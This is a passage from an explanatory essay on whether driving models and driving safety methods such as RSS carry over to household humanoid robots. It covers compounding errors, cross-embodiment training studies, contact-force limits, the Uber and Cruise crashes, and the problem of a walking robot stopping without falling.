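That is a worst case. For a policy that never recovers from its first mistake, the exact expected number of bad steps is about 368 out of 1,000, and the chance of at least one mistake is 63%. In a task of 100 steps, the same policy would average about five bad steps, so making the task ten times longer leads to about 75 times as many. A thousand steps takes only 40 seconds at 25 commands a second, the rate at which Zha and colleagues' model controls a robot arm.

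Driving is fairly forgiving in this respect. People drift within their lane and correct themselves all the time, so ordinary recordings contain many small recoveries, and a car that is slightly off centre can usually steer back. A robot that has knocked a glass off the table can't undo the fall. For such mistakes, the quadratic formula is more realistic.

In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy called DAgger. Engineers let the trained policy act, ask an expert what it should have done in the situations it reached, and add those answers to the training data. If the policy can recover from its mistakes, this can bring the growth in error back towards linear.

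Kong and colleagues tested the method on their ground robots, with route-planning software as the expert. Before the corrections, the policy reached the goal in all 240 indoor tasks but collided in eight, which counted as failures. After training with 83,600 corrective examples, equal to 1.25% of the original data, it passed all 240. The indoor corrections also raised outdoor successes from 211 to 213 out of 225. After training with corrections collected outdoors, the indoor robot failed ten tasks instead of eight.

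*ACE-Brain-0.5* (2026) reports a larger effect for another model in a harder setting, where a simulated agent follows written directions through unfamiliar buildings. Training on recoveries from the model's own wrong turns raised its success rate from 48.6% to 57.4% on one benchmark and from 53.3% to 63.8% on another.

Both groups could easily collect examples of mistakes because the mistakes damaged nothing real. A driving fleet can't supply these examples for a robot, since the relevant situations are the ones that particular robot gets into. The robot has to make the mistakes itself, which means relying on a simulator when they involve contact with people or hot liquids.

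### Moving a driving model to another car

The mildest change of body is a move from one car to another with different cameras. In September 2026, Azevedo and colleagues studied this case by fine-tuning a small vision-language model on Waymo's public dataset to write out a driving path as text from three front cameras. They then tested it, without further training, on 1,000 clips that Nvidia recorded with a different set of cameras.

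They also tried an extra training exercise in which the model had to reconstruct an overhead map of the surrounding vehicles. This reduced the average distance between the predicted and recorded paths by 10.1% and, on a second dataset of rare situations, raised the model's score from 3.90 to 4.64. But the benefit faded as the team added training data from more camera layouts. With three datasets, the model scored 5.13 on the rare situations without the exercise and 4.84 with it.

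The model had apparently already learned much of what the exercise was meant to teach from the variety of cameras in its training data. That is awkward for a company whose main asset is a large fleet of similar cars, because millions more miles with the same camera layout add very little camera variety.

The study also found that fine-tuning made the model worse at answering questions about driving scenes, which the driving scores alone would not have shown. The model answered 29.2% of these questions correctly before fine-tuning, 11.1% after learning to predict paths from one dataset, and 7.0% after learning from two. When such questions made up about a tenth of the training examples, the figure rose to 60.2%. A driving model fine-tuned for household work could lose knowledge in the same way, and a company that only counted completed chores wouldn't notice.

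### Training one model on cars and robots

Several teams have trained a single model on data from both cars and robots. In NaviBridge, Kong and colleagues combined data from indoor and outdoor ground robots, drones and cars. On a benchmark of difficult traffic scenes, NaviBridge achieved a composite driving score of 40.74, compared with 35.19 for a model trained only on driving. The benchmark also checked four safety conditions: avoiding at-fault collisions, staying in the drivable area, driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights. The share of predictions that met all four was 62.05% for NaviBridge and 58.35% for the driving-only model, so NaviBridge still broke at least one condition in 38% of these scenes.

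Here the robots' data helped the car. The ground robots did slightly worse after the team added data from drones and cars, with 229 indoor successes instead of 232 and 210 outdoor successes instead of 211. Differences that small could be chance, and they don't show that driving data helped the ground robots. The team also added the drone and driving data together, so their effects can't be separated.

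NaviBridge also applied behaviour learned from one type of machine to another. The ground robots' training examples end with small movements towards a goal, followed by a stop. After joint training, drones were much better at stopping where they should, and their success rate rose from 42% to 55%. Most of the gain came from drones that no longer flew away after reaching the goal. The car's planned paths also became shorter, by 22 centimetres over four seconds in scenes where both models' plans were safe, and the car made less progress along the road. Kong and colleagues suggest that the stopping examples may be the cause.

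A slightly short path is probably harmless for a car. But if a robot's tendency to stop can transfer to a car, a car's tendency to keep moving can presumably transfer to a humanoid robot, which would be a worse problem.

In *ACE-Brain-0*, Gong, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a more general problem with mixed training. A single model trained on everything scored 7.3 points lower than a driving specialist on driving questions and 1.3 points lower than a robot specialist on robot questions. They attribute this to interference, in which an adjustment that helps with one task undoes an adjustment for another. They did better by training separate specialists in spatial reasoning, driving and drones, merging their weights, and then training the merged model on robot data. That model scored 59.7, compared with 58.1 for the robot specialist.

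The 1.6 points are among the few direct estimates of the effect of driving data on a robot model, but the merged model was also trained on drone data. The robot benchmarks consisted of questions about videos and plans, so a model could correctly answer that the next step is to pick up the sponge without being able to do it.

The successor, ACE-Brain-0.5, does control robots, and it completed 98.2% of the LIBERO tasks. It inherited weights trained on driving data, but its developers didn't report results for a version without that training, so the result doesn't show whether the driving data helped. It scored lower than its predecessor on all six driving benchmarks that the developers used for both models. On one, which tests question answering about road scenes, the score fell from 58.8% to 44.7%.

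Xiaomi reported a more favourable result for its own joint model in *MiMo-Embodied* (2025), with "strong positive transfer" between driving and robot tasks. The paper's 17 robot benchmarks cover planning, spatial understanding and recognising how to interact with objects, so the claim is more about understanding a scene than moving a body safely through it.

### Where driving data could help

The case for transfer is strongest in navigation, because cars and mobile robots both have to find a clear path, avoid obstacles and allow for people who move. The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) describes a robot navigation model whose training data include about 3.2 million driving examples, all converted into the same format of points along a path. The report notes that driving differs from indoor navigation in its higher speeds, lanes, longer viewing distances and dense traffic.

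Kong and colleagues' results may also understate how much driving data could help a large carmaker's robots. Driving made up less than 1% of their examples, about 53,000 out of 8.6 million, and the ground robots already had plenty of data of their own. In their experiments, extra data helped machines with room to improve the most. A company with an enormous driving archive and very few robot recordings might therefore benefit more. A pavement delivery robot would be the obvious machine to test this on.

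Skills learned on simulated paths can also transfer to a real robot. Kong and colleagues ran their model on a four-legged robot without real-world fine-tuning. It turned away from a wall and found its way past an escalator to a bakery counter. But each prediction took about 0.8 seconds, and a person walking at normal speed covers more than a metre in that time.

For manipulation, the encouraging evidence comes from sources closer to the task than driving. In LAP, Zha and colleagues trained a model to describe each movement in words, such as "move forward 5 cm", while a smaller network learned to produce the motor commands. They tested it on three robot arms absent from its training data, with two tasks per arm and 20 trials per task. It completed more than half the trials on average, about twice as many as the best alternative. The publicly available VLAs they tested completed none. The comparison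 is careful because the team also used the same data to train rival models that differed mainly in how they represented actions.

The model's internal representations of the new arms overlapped with those of familiar ones, which suggests a small d in Ben-David's bound but doesn't settle λ. Zha and colleagues also compared the model's predictions with recorded correct actions on unseen robots, which is the kind of labelled evidence needed to estimate λ. The average error was 0.151, against 0.168 for the next-best model. LAP used only single-arm robots, and moving from one arm to another is a much smaller change than moving from a car to a humanoid.

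Video of people also helps. For *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) recorded a few hours of people doing household tasks and trained a robot model on those recordings together with robot data. Success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home rose from 32% to 71%, and at tidying a dresser from 25% to 50%. The gains appeared only after the model had trained on a wide variety of robots, scenes and tasks. The team didn't try to extract gripper commands from the human video, so the model had to learn when to open and close its gripper from the robot data. Driving video would be even less useful for learning gripper control if video of human hands is already a weak source.

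None of these experiments compared humanoid controllers trained with and without driving data. Until one does, driving data can be estimated to help modestly with navigation and scene understanding, but they have not been shown to help with grasping or contact.

### Task success and safety

Most of these studies measured only task completion, but a robot can complete more tasks and also hurt more people, so studies need to measure injuries separately.

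| Study | What counted as a good result | Harm counted in the main results |
|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | Reaching the goal without a collision; a composite driving score | Collisions, and for cars also leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and ignoring traffic lights |
| Azevedo and colleagues | A path close to the recorded one or to paths that people rated highly | None directly, though the ratings may partly reflect safety |
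| Gong and colleagues | Correct answers to questions | None |
| *ACE-Brain-0.5* | Correct answers, reaching the goal, completing simulated tasks | None |
| Zha and colleagues | Completing the whole task | None |

Kong and colleagues measured safety only for machines that are supposed to touch nothing. Counting collisions doesn't work for a robot that has to make contact, because the count doesn't distinguish a handshake from a blow. To tell them apart, engineers would need to record how hard the robot pressed, where, and for how long. Perfect scores also need careful interpretation. A robot with no failures in 240 tasks could still have a true failure rate as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a robot doing 50 tasks a day in a home would have a collision about every other day.

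The gap extends beyond these five studies. Domae and colleagues sorted 21 groups of methods by the stage at which most work remains before a shared model can run on a particular robot. They placed none under safety and recovery. They say this doesn't mean the problem is solved, and conclude that it has yet to become a central research topic. The sorting involved judgement, since the three researchers who did it all agreed on the stage for only 10 of the 21 groups. It also tended to favour earlier stages, because in borderline cases they chose the work that has to come first.

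Their count of missing information is harder to dispute. For seven of nine groups of well-known methods, they found no published figures on how often a person stepped in, how often the robot stopped for safety or how it recovered. A robot with a reported 90% success rate may have had a researcher beside it catching the cups it dropped.

Domae and colleagues propose that developers publish such figures for each new robot, along with a curve showing how performance improves with added effort, such as more demonstrations or human interventions. A company that trained its humanoid with and without the driving model's weights could draw a curve for each version and mark every unsafe contact. If the driving weights halved the number of demonstrations the robot needed but doubled the number of times someone had to pull it away from a person, the success rate alone would show only the benefit.

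## Traffic rules, safe distance and deliberate contact

Traffic rules let a driving policy plan for only a small part of what the people around it could physically do. The driver in the next lane will probably stay there, traffic on a side road will wait at the junction, and a pedestrian facing a red light will usually stay on the pavement. At a kitchen door, people settle who goes first with a glance or half a step back, so a robot has much less information for predicting what they will do.

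### The five rules of RSS

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, turned part of what drivers expect of one another into mathematics. They started from the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS has five rules:

1. Don't hit the vehicle in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
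3. Treat right of way as something that others give, not something to take.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid a crash whenever that is possible without causing another.

These rules are meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash. A car that follows them can still be in one, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from driving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that no collisions would happen if every road user followed the rules.

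In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) describes each formal rule as a condition paired with a response. Software can check the condition from the current positions and speeds. The response, usually braking, prevents a collision if the car begins it while the condition still holds. Hasuo likens the underlying principles to contracts because each driver has to respect them and can plan on the others doing the same.

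For the first rule, the condition is a minimum following distance. Suppose the rear car travels at speed v₁ and the front car at v₂. In the worst case the rules allow for, the front car suddenly brakes at a rate b₂ and stops after v₂²/(2b₂). The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, and at worst it spends that time accelerating at a rate a. It covers v₁ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v₁ + aρ. It then brakes at a gentler rate b₁, which takes another (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b₁). The gap has to cover the difference between the two cars' stopping distances:

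d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The formula compares only where the cars stop, which is enough because the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped. The front car brakes harder, so once the two speeds match, it is slower from then on and the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

Take two cars at 20 m/s, with a response time of 1 second, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. The rear car covers 21 metres while responding and 60.5 metres while braking, and the front car covers 25 metres:

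d = 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres

With a response time of 0.3 seconds, a value Hasuo gives as an example, the distance falls to about 34 metres.

The proof holds only if the front car brakes no harder than assumed. If it brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres, and the rear car can hit it at about 6 m/s. Assuming that the front car could stop instantly would remove this risk but raise the required distance to 81.5 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that this would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set the assumed values. IEEE 2846, an engineering standard published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model should make about other road users, such as how hard they may brake or accelerate and how long they take to respond, but it doesn't set the numbers.

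### When a pedestrian broke the rules

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away, and signs told pedestrians not to cross there. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found in its crash report that the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

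Uber's software predicted where an object would go partly by giving it a goal based on its category. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. It gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could use their movement to predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified this woman as a pedestrian. Its label for her switched several times between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and after each switch it ignored her earlier positions. She was walking across the road, but the software predicted either that she would stay still or that she would travel along a lane.

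The car first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was travelling at about 20 m/s and was a little over 100 metres away. The rear car in the worked example needs 81.5 metres to stop from that speed, so the same gentle braking would have stopped this car in time. But the software did not identify an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do to prevent violent reactions to false alarms. The design also did not allow hard braking just to make an unavoidable crash less severe. The car was still travelling at 39 mph when the operator, who had been looking down while her phone streamed a television show, began to steer.

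Uber's software did not follow RSS, but the third RSS rule covers this case. A pedestrian without priority may still step into the road, and the car must stop if it has room. The rule works only if the perception system provides the person's position and motion. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake even when braking can only reduce the force of a crash.

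Pedestrians used that stretch of road, which had no pavement. Three months later, the city counted 66 of them in 24 hours, though a nearby concert may have raised the number. A kitchen has no crosswalks, so software that inferred people's goals from road markings would have no markings to use there.

### Keeping a robot away from people

Robot engineers can use speed and separation monitoring, which doesn't need traffic rules. It is one of the methods in ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share a workspace with people, and it requires a robot to stop before a person can reach it. *Safe physical HRI* (Svarny, Tesar and colleagues, 2019) gives the minimum distance as the sum of six terms. The table shows their values for a robot moving at 1 m/s that takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 1.5 m/s², while a person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. Once it starts braking, the robot takes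 0.67 seconds to stop.

| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The person's movement while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.3 + 0.67) | 1.55 m |
| The robot's movement while it reacts | 1 × 0.3 | 0.30 m |
| The robot's movement while it brakes | 1² / (2 × 1.5) | 0.33 m |
| How far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it | Depends on the sensor | Added margin |
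| Error in the person's measured position | Depends on the sensor | Added margin |
| Error in the robot's measured position | Depends on the robot | Added margin |

The first three terms come to about 2.2 metres, before the margins.

RSS subtracts the front car's stopping distance, on the assumption that the front car can't stop dead. Speed and separation monitoring subtracts nothing, because it assumes that the person keeps walking straight at the robot until the robot has stopped. The person has no duty to do anything, and the only assumption about them is a maximum speed. In a study of deep-learning methods for detecting people near a robot arm, Bricher and Müller (2025) use 1.6 m/s when the person is more than half a metre away and 2 m/s when they are closer, unless sensors measure the actual speed. Someone running at 10 km/h exceeds both, and the robot in the table would need about 3.3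 metres of separation.

A robot arm bolted to a table can work much closer to people than the moving robot can, because it reacts in milliseconds and can brake very hard without falling over. The survey *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a distance of 0.236 metres, before sensing margins, for an arm moving at 5 m/s. This figure assumes the arm stops within 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second. An arm braking steadily over that time would travel 25 centimetres, so 0.44 metres is probably more realistic, which is still far less than the moving robot needs.

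A humanoid's stopping time is harder to determine. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a work area with a light curtain, a row of beams that triggers a stop when someone breaks them. The curtain must be 16 centimetres farther away for each extra tenth of a second the robot takes to stop, and that time depends on its balancing software and where it is in its stride. The robot can also walk towards the curtain, so the engineers had to restrict its route and speed. They report a worst-case distance based on measured stopping times, but do not claim it is certified.

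Engineers can solve the same formula for the highest safe speed at a given distance, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does. Without margins, the robot in the table may approach at 1 m/s from 2.2 metres away but only at 0.35 m/s from 1 metre. At 0.48 metres its speed must be zero, because the person could cover that distance before the robot began to brake.

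To hand someone a cup, the robot has to come closer than the safe distance. It could hold the cup out and wait motionless for the person to take it, but it would still have to open its fingers while the person's hand was on the cup. Waiting also wouldn't work for a patient who can't reach out from bed.

### Making contact safe

ISO/TS 15066 has a second method, power and force limiting, which lets a moving robot touch someone as long as the contact stays below limits for pain or injury. The limits vary by body part, and engineers can convert them into a maximum speed for the robot.

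In a simple version of the calculation, the body part behaves like a spring with stiffness k, and F is the largest force it may receive. Let m₁ be the mass of the part of the robot that effectively takes part in the collision, and m₂ the corresponding mass of the person. They combine into a single value μ, where 1/μ = 1/m₁ + 1/m₂. At a closing speed v, the collision has to absorb an energy of ½μv². A spring compressed until it pushes back with force F has absorbed F²/(2k). Setting the two equal gives the speed limit:

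v = F / √(kμ)

Suppose the force limit is 140 newtons, the stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre and the person's effective mass is 40 kilograms. A light arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms could touch them at up to 0.46 m/s. If the robot walks into them with an effective mass of 30 kilograms, the speed limit is 0.21 m/s. Industrial robots also have a reduced-speed mode, where the standard treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) warn in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* that heavy robots can exceed the force limits even at that speed.

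The robot has to slow down before contact. Thumm and colleagues note that if it waits until its motors detect a collision, it reacts too late to reduce the first spike in force by much.

A robot can combine the two methods by moving quickly while people are far away and slowing to a contact-safe speed as they approach. Svarny and colleagues tested this with an arm that moved at up to 1 m/s, slowed to 0.42 m/s when a person came near, and stopped only if the person's head came too close. This arrangement performed best of those they tried. Bricher and Müller's version reduced the time for a screwing task by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. Both were feasibility studies, and neither used a certified safety system. Svarny and colleagues also tracked only the head, upper body and hips, and assumed that the operator would behave normally. Those choices are reasonable at a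 workbench, but a home robot that relied on them could miss a child's hand on the kitchen floor.

How much force is safe also depends on whether the person can move away. A hand that the robot bumps in mid-air will give way, while one that it presses against a table can't. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments in which people could safely withstand up to 20 times more force when they were free to move. Their system, SARA shield, therefore checks for trapping many times a second:

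1. It takes the robot's next intended movement and adds a braking movement that would bring the robot to a stop.
2. It works out every place that each part of the robot and each part of the person could reach in that time.
3. If the two could meet, it checks whether the robot could trap the person against a surface or between two of its own parts.
4. It compares the robot's energy with the limit for that body part and that type of contact.
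5. If the plan passes, the robot carries out the intended movement. If not, it follows the last braking movement that passed.

In experiments with motion-tracking equipment, the robot stayed within the contact limits and worked faster than with earlier methods. The guarantee assumes that the system knows where the person is to within a fixed error and has a model of every surface that could trap them. It also assumes that the person moves no faster than 1.6 m/s and doesn't push themselves into a harmful contact. In a home, an open cupboard door would make the model of surfaces wrong. A toddler who runs into the robot would violate the assumption about harmful contact, although running into a table might hurt just as much.

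Power and force limiting also has gaps that matter more in a home than in a factory. A robot pressing with 10 newtons produces 100 times as much pressure through a knife edge of one square millimetre as through a pad of one square centimetre. According to research cited by Thumm and colleagues, the standard's limits are too high to prevent skin damage when a robot traps someone against a sharp edge. The formula also leaves out temperature, so a robot can stay well under every force limit and still burn someone by spilling hot tea on them.

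The formula can wrongly give a higher speed limit for contact with children than with adults. If the person's effective mass falls from 40 to 10 kilograms and nothing else changes, the limit for the 30-kilogram robot rises from 0.21 to 0.32 m/s. A lighter body moves away more easily, but it may also fall over. Engineers would need separate force and stiffness values for children, but the pain limits in ISO/TS 15066 come from tests on adults. Robot hands at the height of an adult's hips may also be level with a child's face.

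The method does not cover a falling humanoid. If a 60-kilogram robot's centre of mass drops by 85 centimetres, the fall releases about 500 joules, compared with the energy limit of 0.4 joules in the example above.

### Rewriting RSS for a home

Engineers could try to translate the five rules directly. The table gives one possible version and what makes each rule hard to apply.

| Rule on the road | Possible rule in a home | Difficulty |
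|---|---|---|
| Don't hit the vehicle in front | Be able to stop before reaching a person | Some tasks require contact |
| Don't cut in recklessly | Don't step or reach across someone's path | Without lanes, the robot has to guess the path |
| Right of way is given, not taken | Let people go first | A robot waiting in a doorway may block someone carrying a hot pan |
| Be careful where visibility is limited | Slow down near doors and furniture that could hide a child | Homes are full of such places, so the robot would nearly always be slow |
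| Avoid a crash without causing another | Step aside or abandon the task to prevent harm | Letting go of a pan or stepping backwards may hurt someone else |

RSS can be applied where there are no lanes. In car parks, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compare the paths that two vehicles could take. The distance is safe if the vehicles can't collide when both brake or, in some cases, when one brakes and the other carries on. The researchers treat pedestrians similarly. Assuming a response time of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², they calculate that a car must be able to stay at least 50 centimetres from someone standing in a residential street, so a robot following the same rule could not hand anyone a cup.

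A larger problem is deciding what counts as reasonable behaviour. On the road, assuming that others will behave reasonably limits what a car must plan for. A car with a green light may assume that a pedestrian waiting at the crossing will stay there. If she steps out when it is too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS. That is a defensible way to divide responsibility between adults, but a two-year-old can't be expected to take responsibility for avoiding a collision.

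For a toddler, "reasonable" can only mean whatever she is physically able to do. The robot's designers would need to know how fast she can run, how far she can reach and how suddenly she can turn. The pedestrian model in RSS assumes a limit on how quickly people change direction and, in an emergency, assumes that they continue in a straight line after the response time. A toddler may turn back, sit down or grab the robot's leg. Planning for all of this makes the robot safer but slower, much as assuming that the car in front could stop instantly lengthens the gap between cars.

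Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, argue that engineers can't write rules by hand for every situation a robot might meet in an open environment. They instead specify only what people do to avoid an accident. A designer chooses a backup action for the robot, such as gradual braking, and a set of backup actions for the person, such as slowing down while steering in any direction. Before each movement, the software checks whether the robot and the person could still stop safely if both used their backup actions from then on. If they couldn't, the robot brakes immediately. In simulated driving, this prevented accidents with simulated people and with real people at a keyboard, even when the robot's main controller ignored humans.

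The method allows for a wide range of behaviour, but it assumes that people always put avoiding an accident first. To cover a toddler who doesn't, designers could include "keeps running" among her backup actions. The software would then have to plan for her never stopping, and the method would lose most of its advantage over worst-case planning.

Another option is to learn from data how people share the work of avoiding each other, as Cosner, Chen and colleagues did in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (2023), using recordings of real traffic. Suppose the gap between a robot and a toddler can safely shrink by 1 m/s at their current distance. An even split would let each approach at 0.5 m/s. If the robot takes on more responsibility, it has to stand still and the toddler may approach at 1 m/s. If she runs at 2 m/s,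 the robot has to back away at 1 m/s, which it may not be able to do with a kitchen counter behind it.

A model trained on family life might learn that adults take nearly all the responsibility around small children and less around a ten-year-old. It couldn't learn this from traffic recordings. The mathematical guarantee holds only if everyone does the share the model assigns them, so it fails if the model assigns too much to a child.

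Mobileye's *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS™* (2023) presents the openness of RSS as one of its main strengths. The company has published the model and invites outsiders to find a situation that a car following it couldn't handle. It says the car plans for "reasonable worst-case assumptions" instead of every possible event, and that each country can adjust the values to favour longer distances or smoother traffic. The article covers only cars, but a similar case could be made for robots. When a robot hurts someone, investigators can check a written assumption about how fast people move more easily than one inside a neural network, which is hard to find.

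This argument is strongest for warehouses, whose operators can give forklifts priority and train adult workers to follow the rules. For homes, SARA shield is closer than the five road rules to what a robot needs, because it has conditions for both avoiding contact and keeping it safe. But it treats a stopped robot as safe, which holds for an arm bolted to a table but not always for a robot on two legs.

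## Stopping safely when the robot can fall

A self-driving car reaches its minimal risk condition by stopping, at the roadside if it can still steer there and otherwise in its lane. Developers fit backup brakes, steering motors and power supplies so that the car can still stop after a single fault. Once the car has stopped, the parking brake holds it without software or battery power.

A stationary car is also very hard to tip over. If its centre of mass is 55 centimetres above the road and its wheels are 1.6 metres apart, it would have to tilt about 55 degrees before rolling on to its side. Other traffic may still hit it, but it won't move or fall on its own.

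### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The car braked hard but ran over her and stopped with her underneath. It then started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph.

The car was designed to reach a minimal risk condition after a minor collision by pulling over, which would have been reasonable after a scraped door. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. One camera had the woman's lower legs in view until the final stop, but the software didn't track them. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software so that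 they would stay put after a similar crash.

The car had working brakes and a stable body, but it still made the wrong kind of stop because it had misidentified what had just happened. A humanoid needs more information than a car to select the right stop, including which foot its weight is on, what it is holding and whether anyone is leaning on it.

### Stop categories

The electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stops for factory machinery, based on when the motors lose power.

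| Category | Power to the motors | Industrial arm | Walking humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut immediately | Brakes clamp the joints and the arm halts | Falls |
| 1 | Stays on during a controlled stop, then cut | Slows down smoothly, then the brakes clamp | Stops walking, but falls when the power goes unless it has sat or knelt first |
| 2 | Stays on during the stop and afterwards | Holds its position under power | Stands and balances for as long as its battery, motors and software work |

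Cutting the power is the usual last resort for stopping an arm bolted to the floor. The joint brakes engage when the current stops, so a fault that cuts the power also stops the arm. Standard Bots' *Safety*, a manual chapter for one industrial arm, gives 600 milliseconds as the longest time between an emergency stop and loss of power. The stopped arm can still leave someone's hand trapped, but it won't fall on them.

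Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* explains that the same stop leaves a walking humanoid unable to catch itself. Its author, Nathan Bivans, has an interest in the problem because he is chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, which sells safety controls for robots, but the physics is not in dispute.

Brakes in every joint wouldn't solve it either. A walking robot is always partway through a fall that its next step will catch. In a simple model that treats the robot as a single mass at a constant height h, moving forward at speed v, it can come to rest only if it puts its weight on a spot at a distance

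d = v√(h/g)

ahead of its centre of mass, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Roboticists call this spot the capture point. For a robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres up, walking at 1 m/s, it is about 30 centimetres ahead. If the toes of the foot on the floor reach only 15 centimetres ahead, a robot that locks its joints will topple over them, so it has to take another step before it can stop. Below about 0.5 m/s, the capture point is within reach of the toes and the robot can stop without stepping.

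The standards require an emergency stop to be category 0 or category 1, so the power must eventually go off. This creates a further difficulty for humanoids, because a robot that is still standing when the power goes off will fall over.

### When freezing does harm

A robot that keeps its balance can still hurt someone by stopping, depending on what it has in its hands.

Suppose a 60-kilogram robot is carrying a 20-kilogram box 40 centimetres in front of its own centre of mass. The box moves the combined centre of mass 10 centimetres forward, from 15 centimetres behind the toes to 5. Unless the robot leans back, the highest speed from which it can stop without taking another step falls from about 0.5 m/s to less than 0.2 m/s.

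Carrying a pan of hot oil limits how hard the robot can brake. Stopping from 1 m/s in 0.3 seconds tilts the surface of the oil by about 19 degrees. In a pan 24 centimetres across, the oil rises about 4 centimetres at the front edge, before any sloshing. If the robot brakes more gently, it travels further and may hit the person it was stopping to avoid. Stopping also doesn't remove the hazard, because the robot is still holding hot oil at the height of a child's head.

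Stopping safely is hardest when the robot is holding a person. If a care robot is halfway through lifting someone out of bed, cutting the power drops them. Locking the joints leaves them hanging in a grip they can't open, in a position they may not be able to hold. The safest response is probably to lower them back on to the bed, which means continuing to move after the stop command. A car can use much the same end state on every trip, but a general-purpose robot needs a different one for each kind of task and has to recognise which task it is doing.

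### The fail-passive gap

Safety engineers call a machine fail-passive if it becomes safe when it loses power. In August 2026, four Siemens engineers called the difference between such machines and balancing robots the "fail-passive gap". Their study, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, tried to identify which part of a humanoid's safety system can't be rated under existing standards.

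They used a Unitree G1, a small Chinese-made humanoid, which carried one-inch cubes between two stations in a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres. The safety system around it had three parts:

- **Detection.** A light curtain registers someone entering, or someone presses an emergency stop button.
- **Evaluation.** A safety-rated industrial computer decides that the robot must stop.
- **Reaction.** A stop message travels to the robot over a wireless link, and software on the robot tells its balancing policy to come to a standing halt. The robot then stays put until a person resets the system.

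Engineers can rate detection and evaluation with established methods because manufacturers know how often such components fail. As an example of a complete rating, the study cites a Siemens emergency stop design for an ordinary machine. The whole stop fails dangerously about once in 136 million hours, comfortably within the most demanding industrial level. Its reaction part is a pair of heavy-duty switches that cut the power.

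A humanoid can't use those switches and relies on its balancing policy instead. Nobody has established how often that policy fails to stop the robot without a fall, so the overall failure rate of the humanoid's safety system is unknown. The engineers also haven't yet calculated the failure rates for the detection and evaluation parts of their installation, but they know how to do it.

The robot also had an onboard lidar that stopped it in front of obstacles. The engineers left the lidar out of their safety argument because they hadn't established how reliable it was or whether it could fail together with the rest of the system. A pedestrian detector from a self-driving car might prevent many accidents in a humanoid, but it likewise wouldn't count toward the rating until someone had measured how often it missed people from the robot's viewpoint.

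The study breaks down the time the robot takes to stop:

| Stage | Time | Can existing standards rate it? |
|---|---|---|
| The light curtain registers a person | 11 ms | Yes |
| The signal reaches the safety computer | 4–10 ms | Yes |
| The safety computer decides | 15–40 ms | Yes |
| The stop message crosses the wireless link | 30–39 ms, with a cut-off at 192 ms | Yes |
| Software on the robot receives it | 5–20 ms | No |
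| The robot reaches a balanced halt | 300–1,000 ms | No |

The last stage takes nearly all the time, and nobody can certify it. The engineers give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, but that seems to assume the ordinary wireless delay. With the full 192 milliseconds that the system tolerates before it declares the link lost, the total is about 1.27 seconds.

The engineers then cut the communication link in four ways, three times each. Each time, the robot came to a stable halt in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds without falling. That is encouraging, but at the usual 95% confidence level, 12 successes are also compatible with a robot that falls in about a fifth of its stops. They left full measurements of stopping distance to a later study.

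Some of the difficulty would remain even with perfect measurements. Harder braking nearly always shortens a car's stop, but braking too hard can push a humanoid beyond what its balancing policy can correct and make it fall. If the command comes while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to put that foot down first. A standing robot also has to keep balancing for as long as the stop lasts, so a software crash ten minutes later can still make it fall on someone who has come to inspect it.

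The engineers tentatively compare their stop to category 1. But the robot keeps its power while it stands, so category 2 seems a closer match unless something later lowers the robot and switches it off. The engineers say they can't classify the stop firmly until someone has verified what the robot does internally.

### Predicting whether a stop will work

In March 2026, Sun, Pan and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens tried to work out in advance when a humanoid can stop safely. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, they ask, "If we press the button, would the robot survive the stop?"

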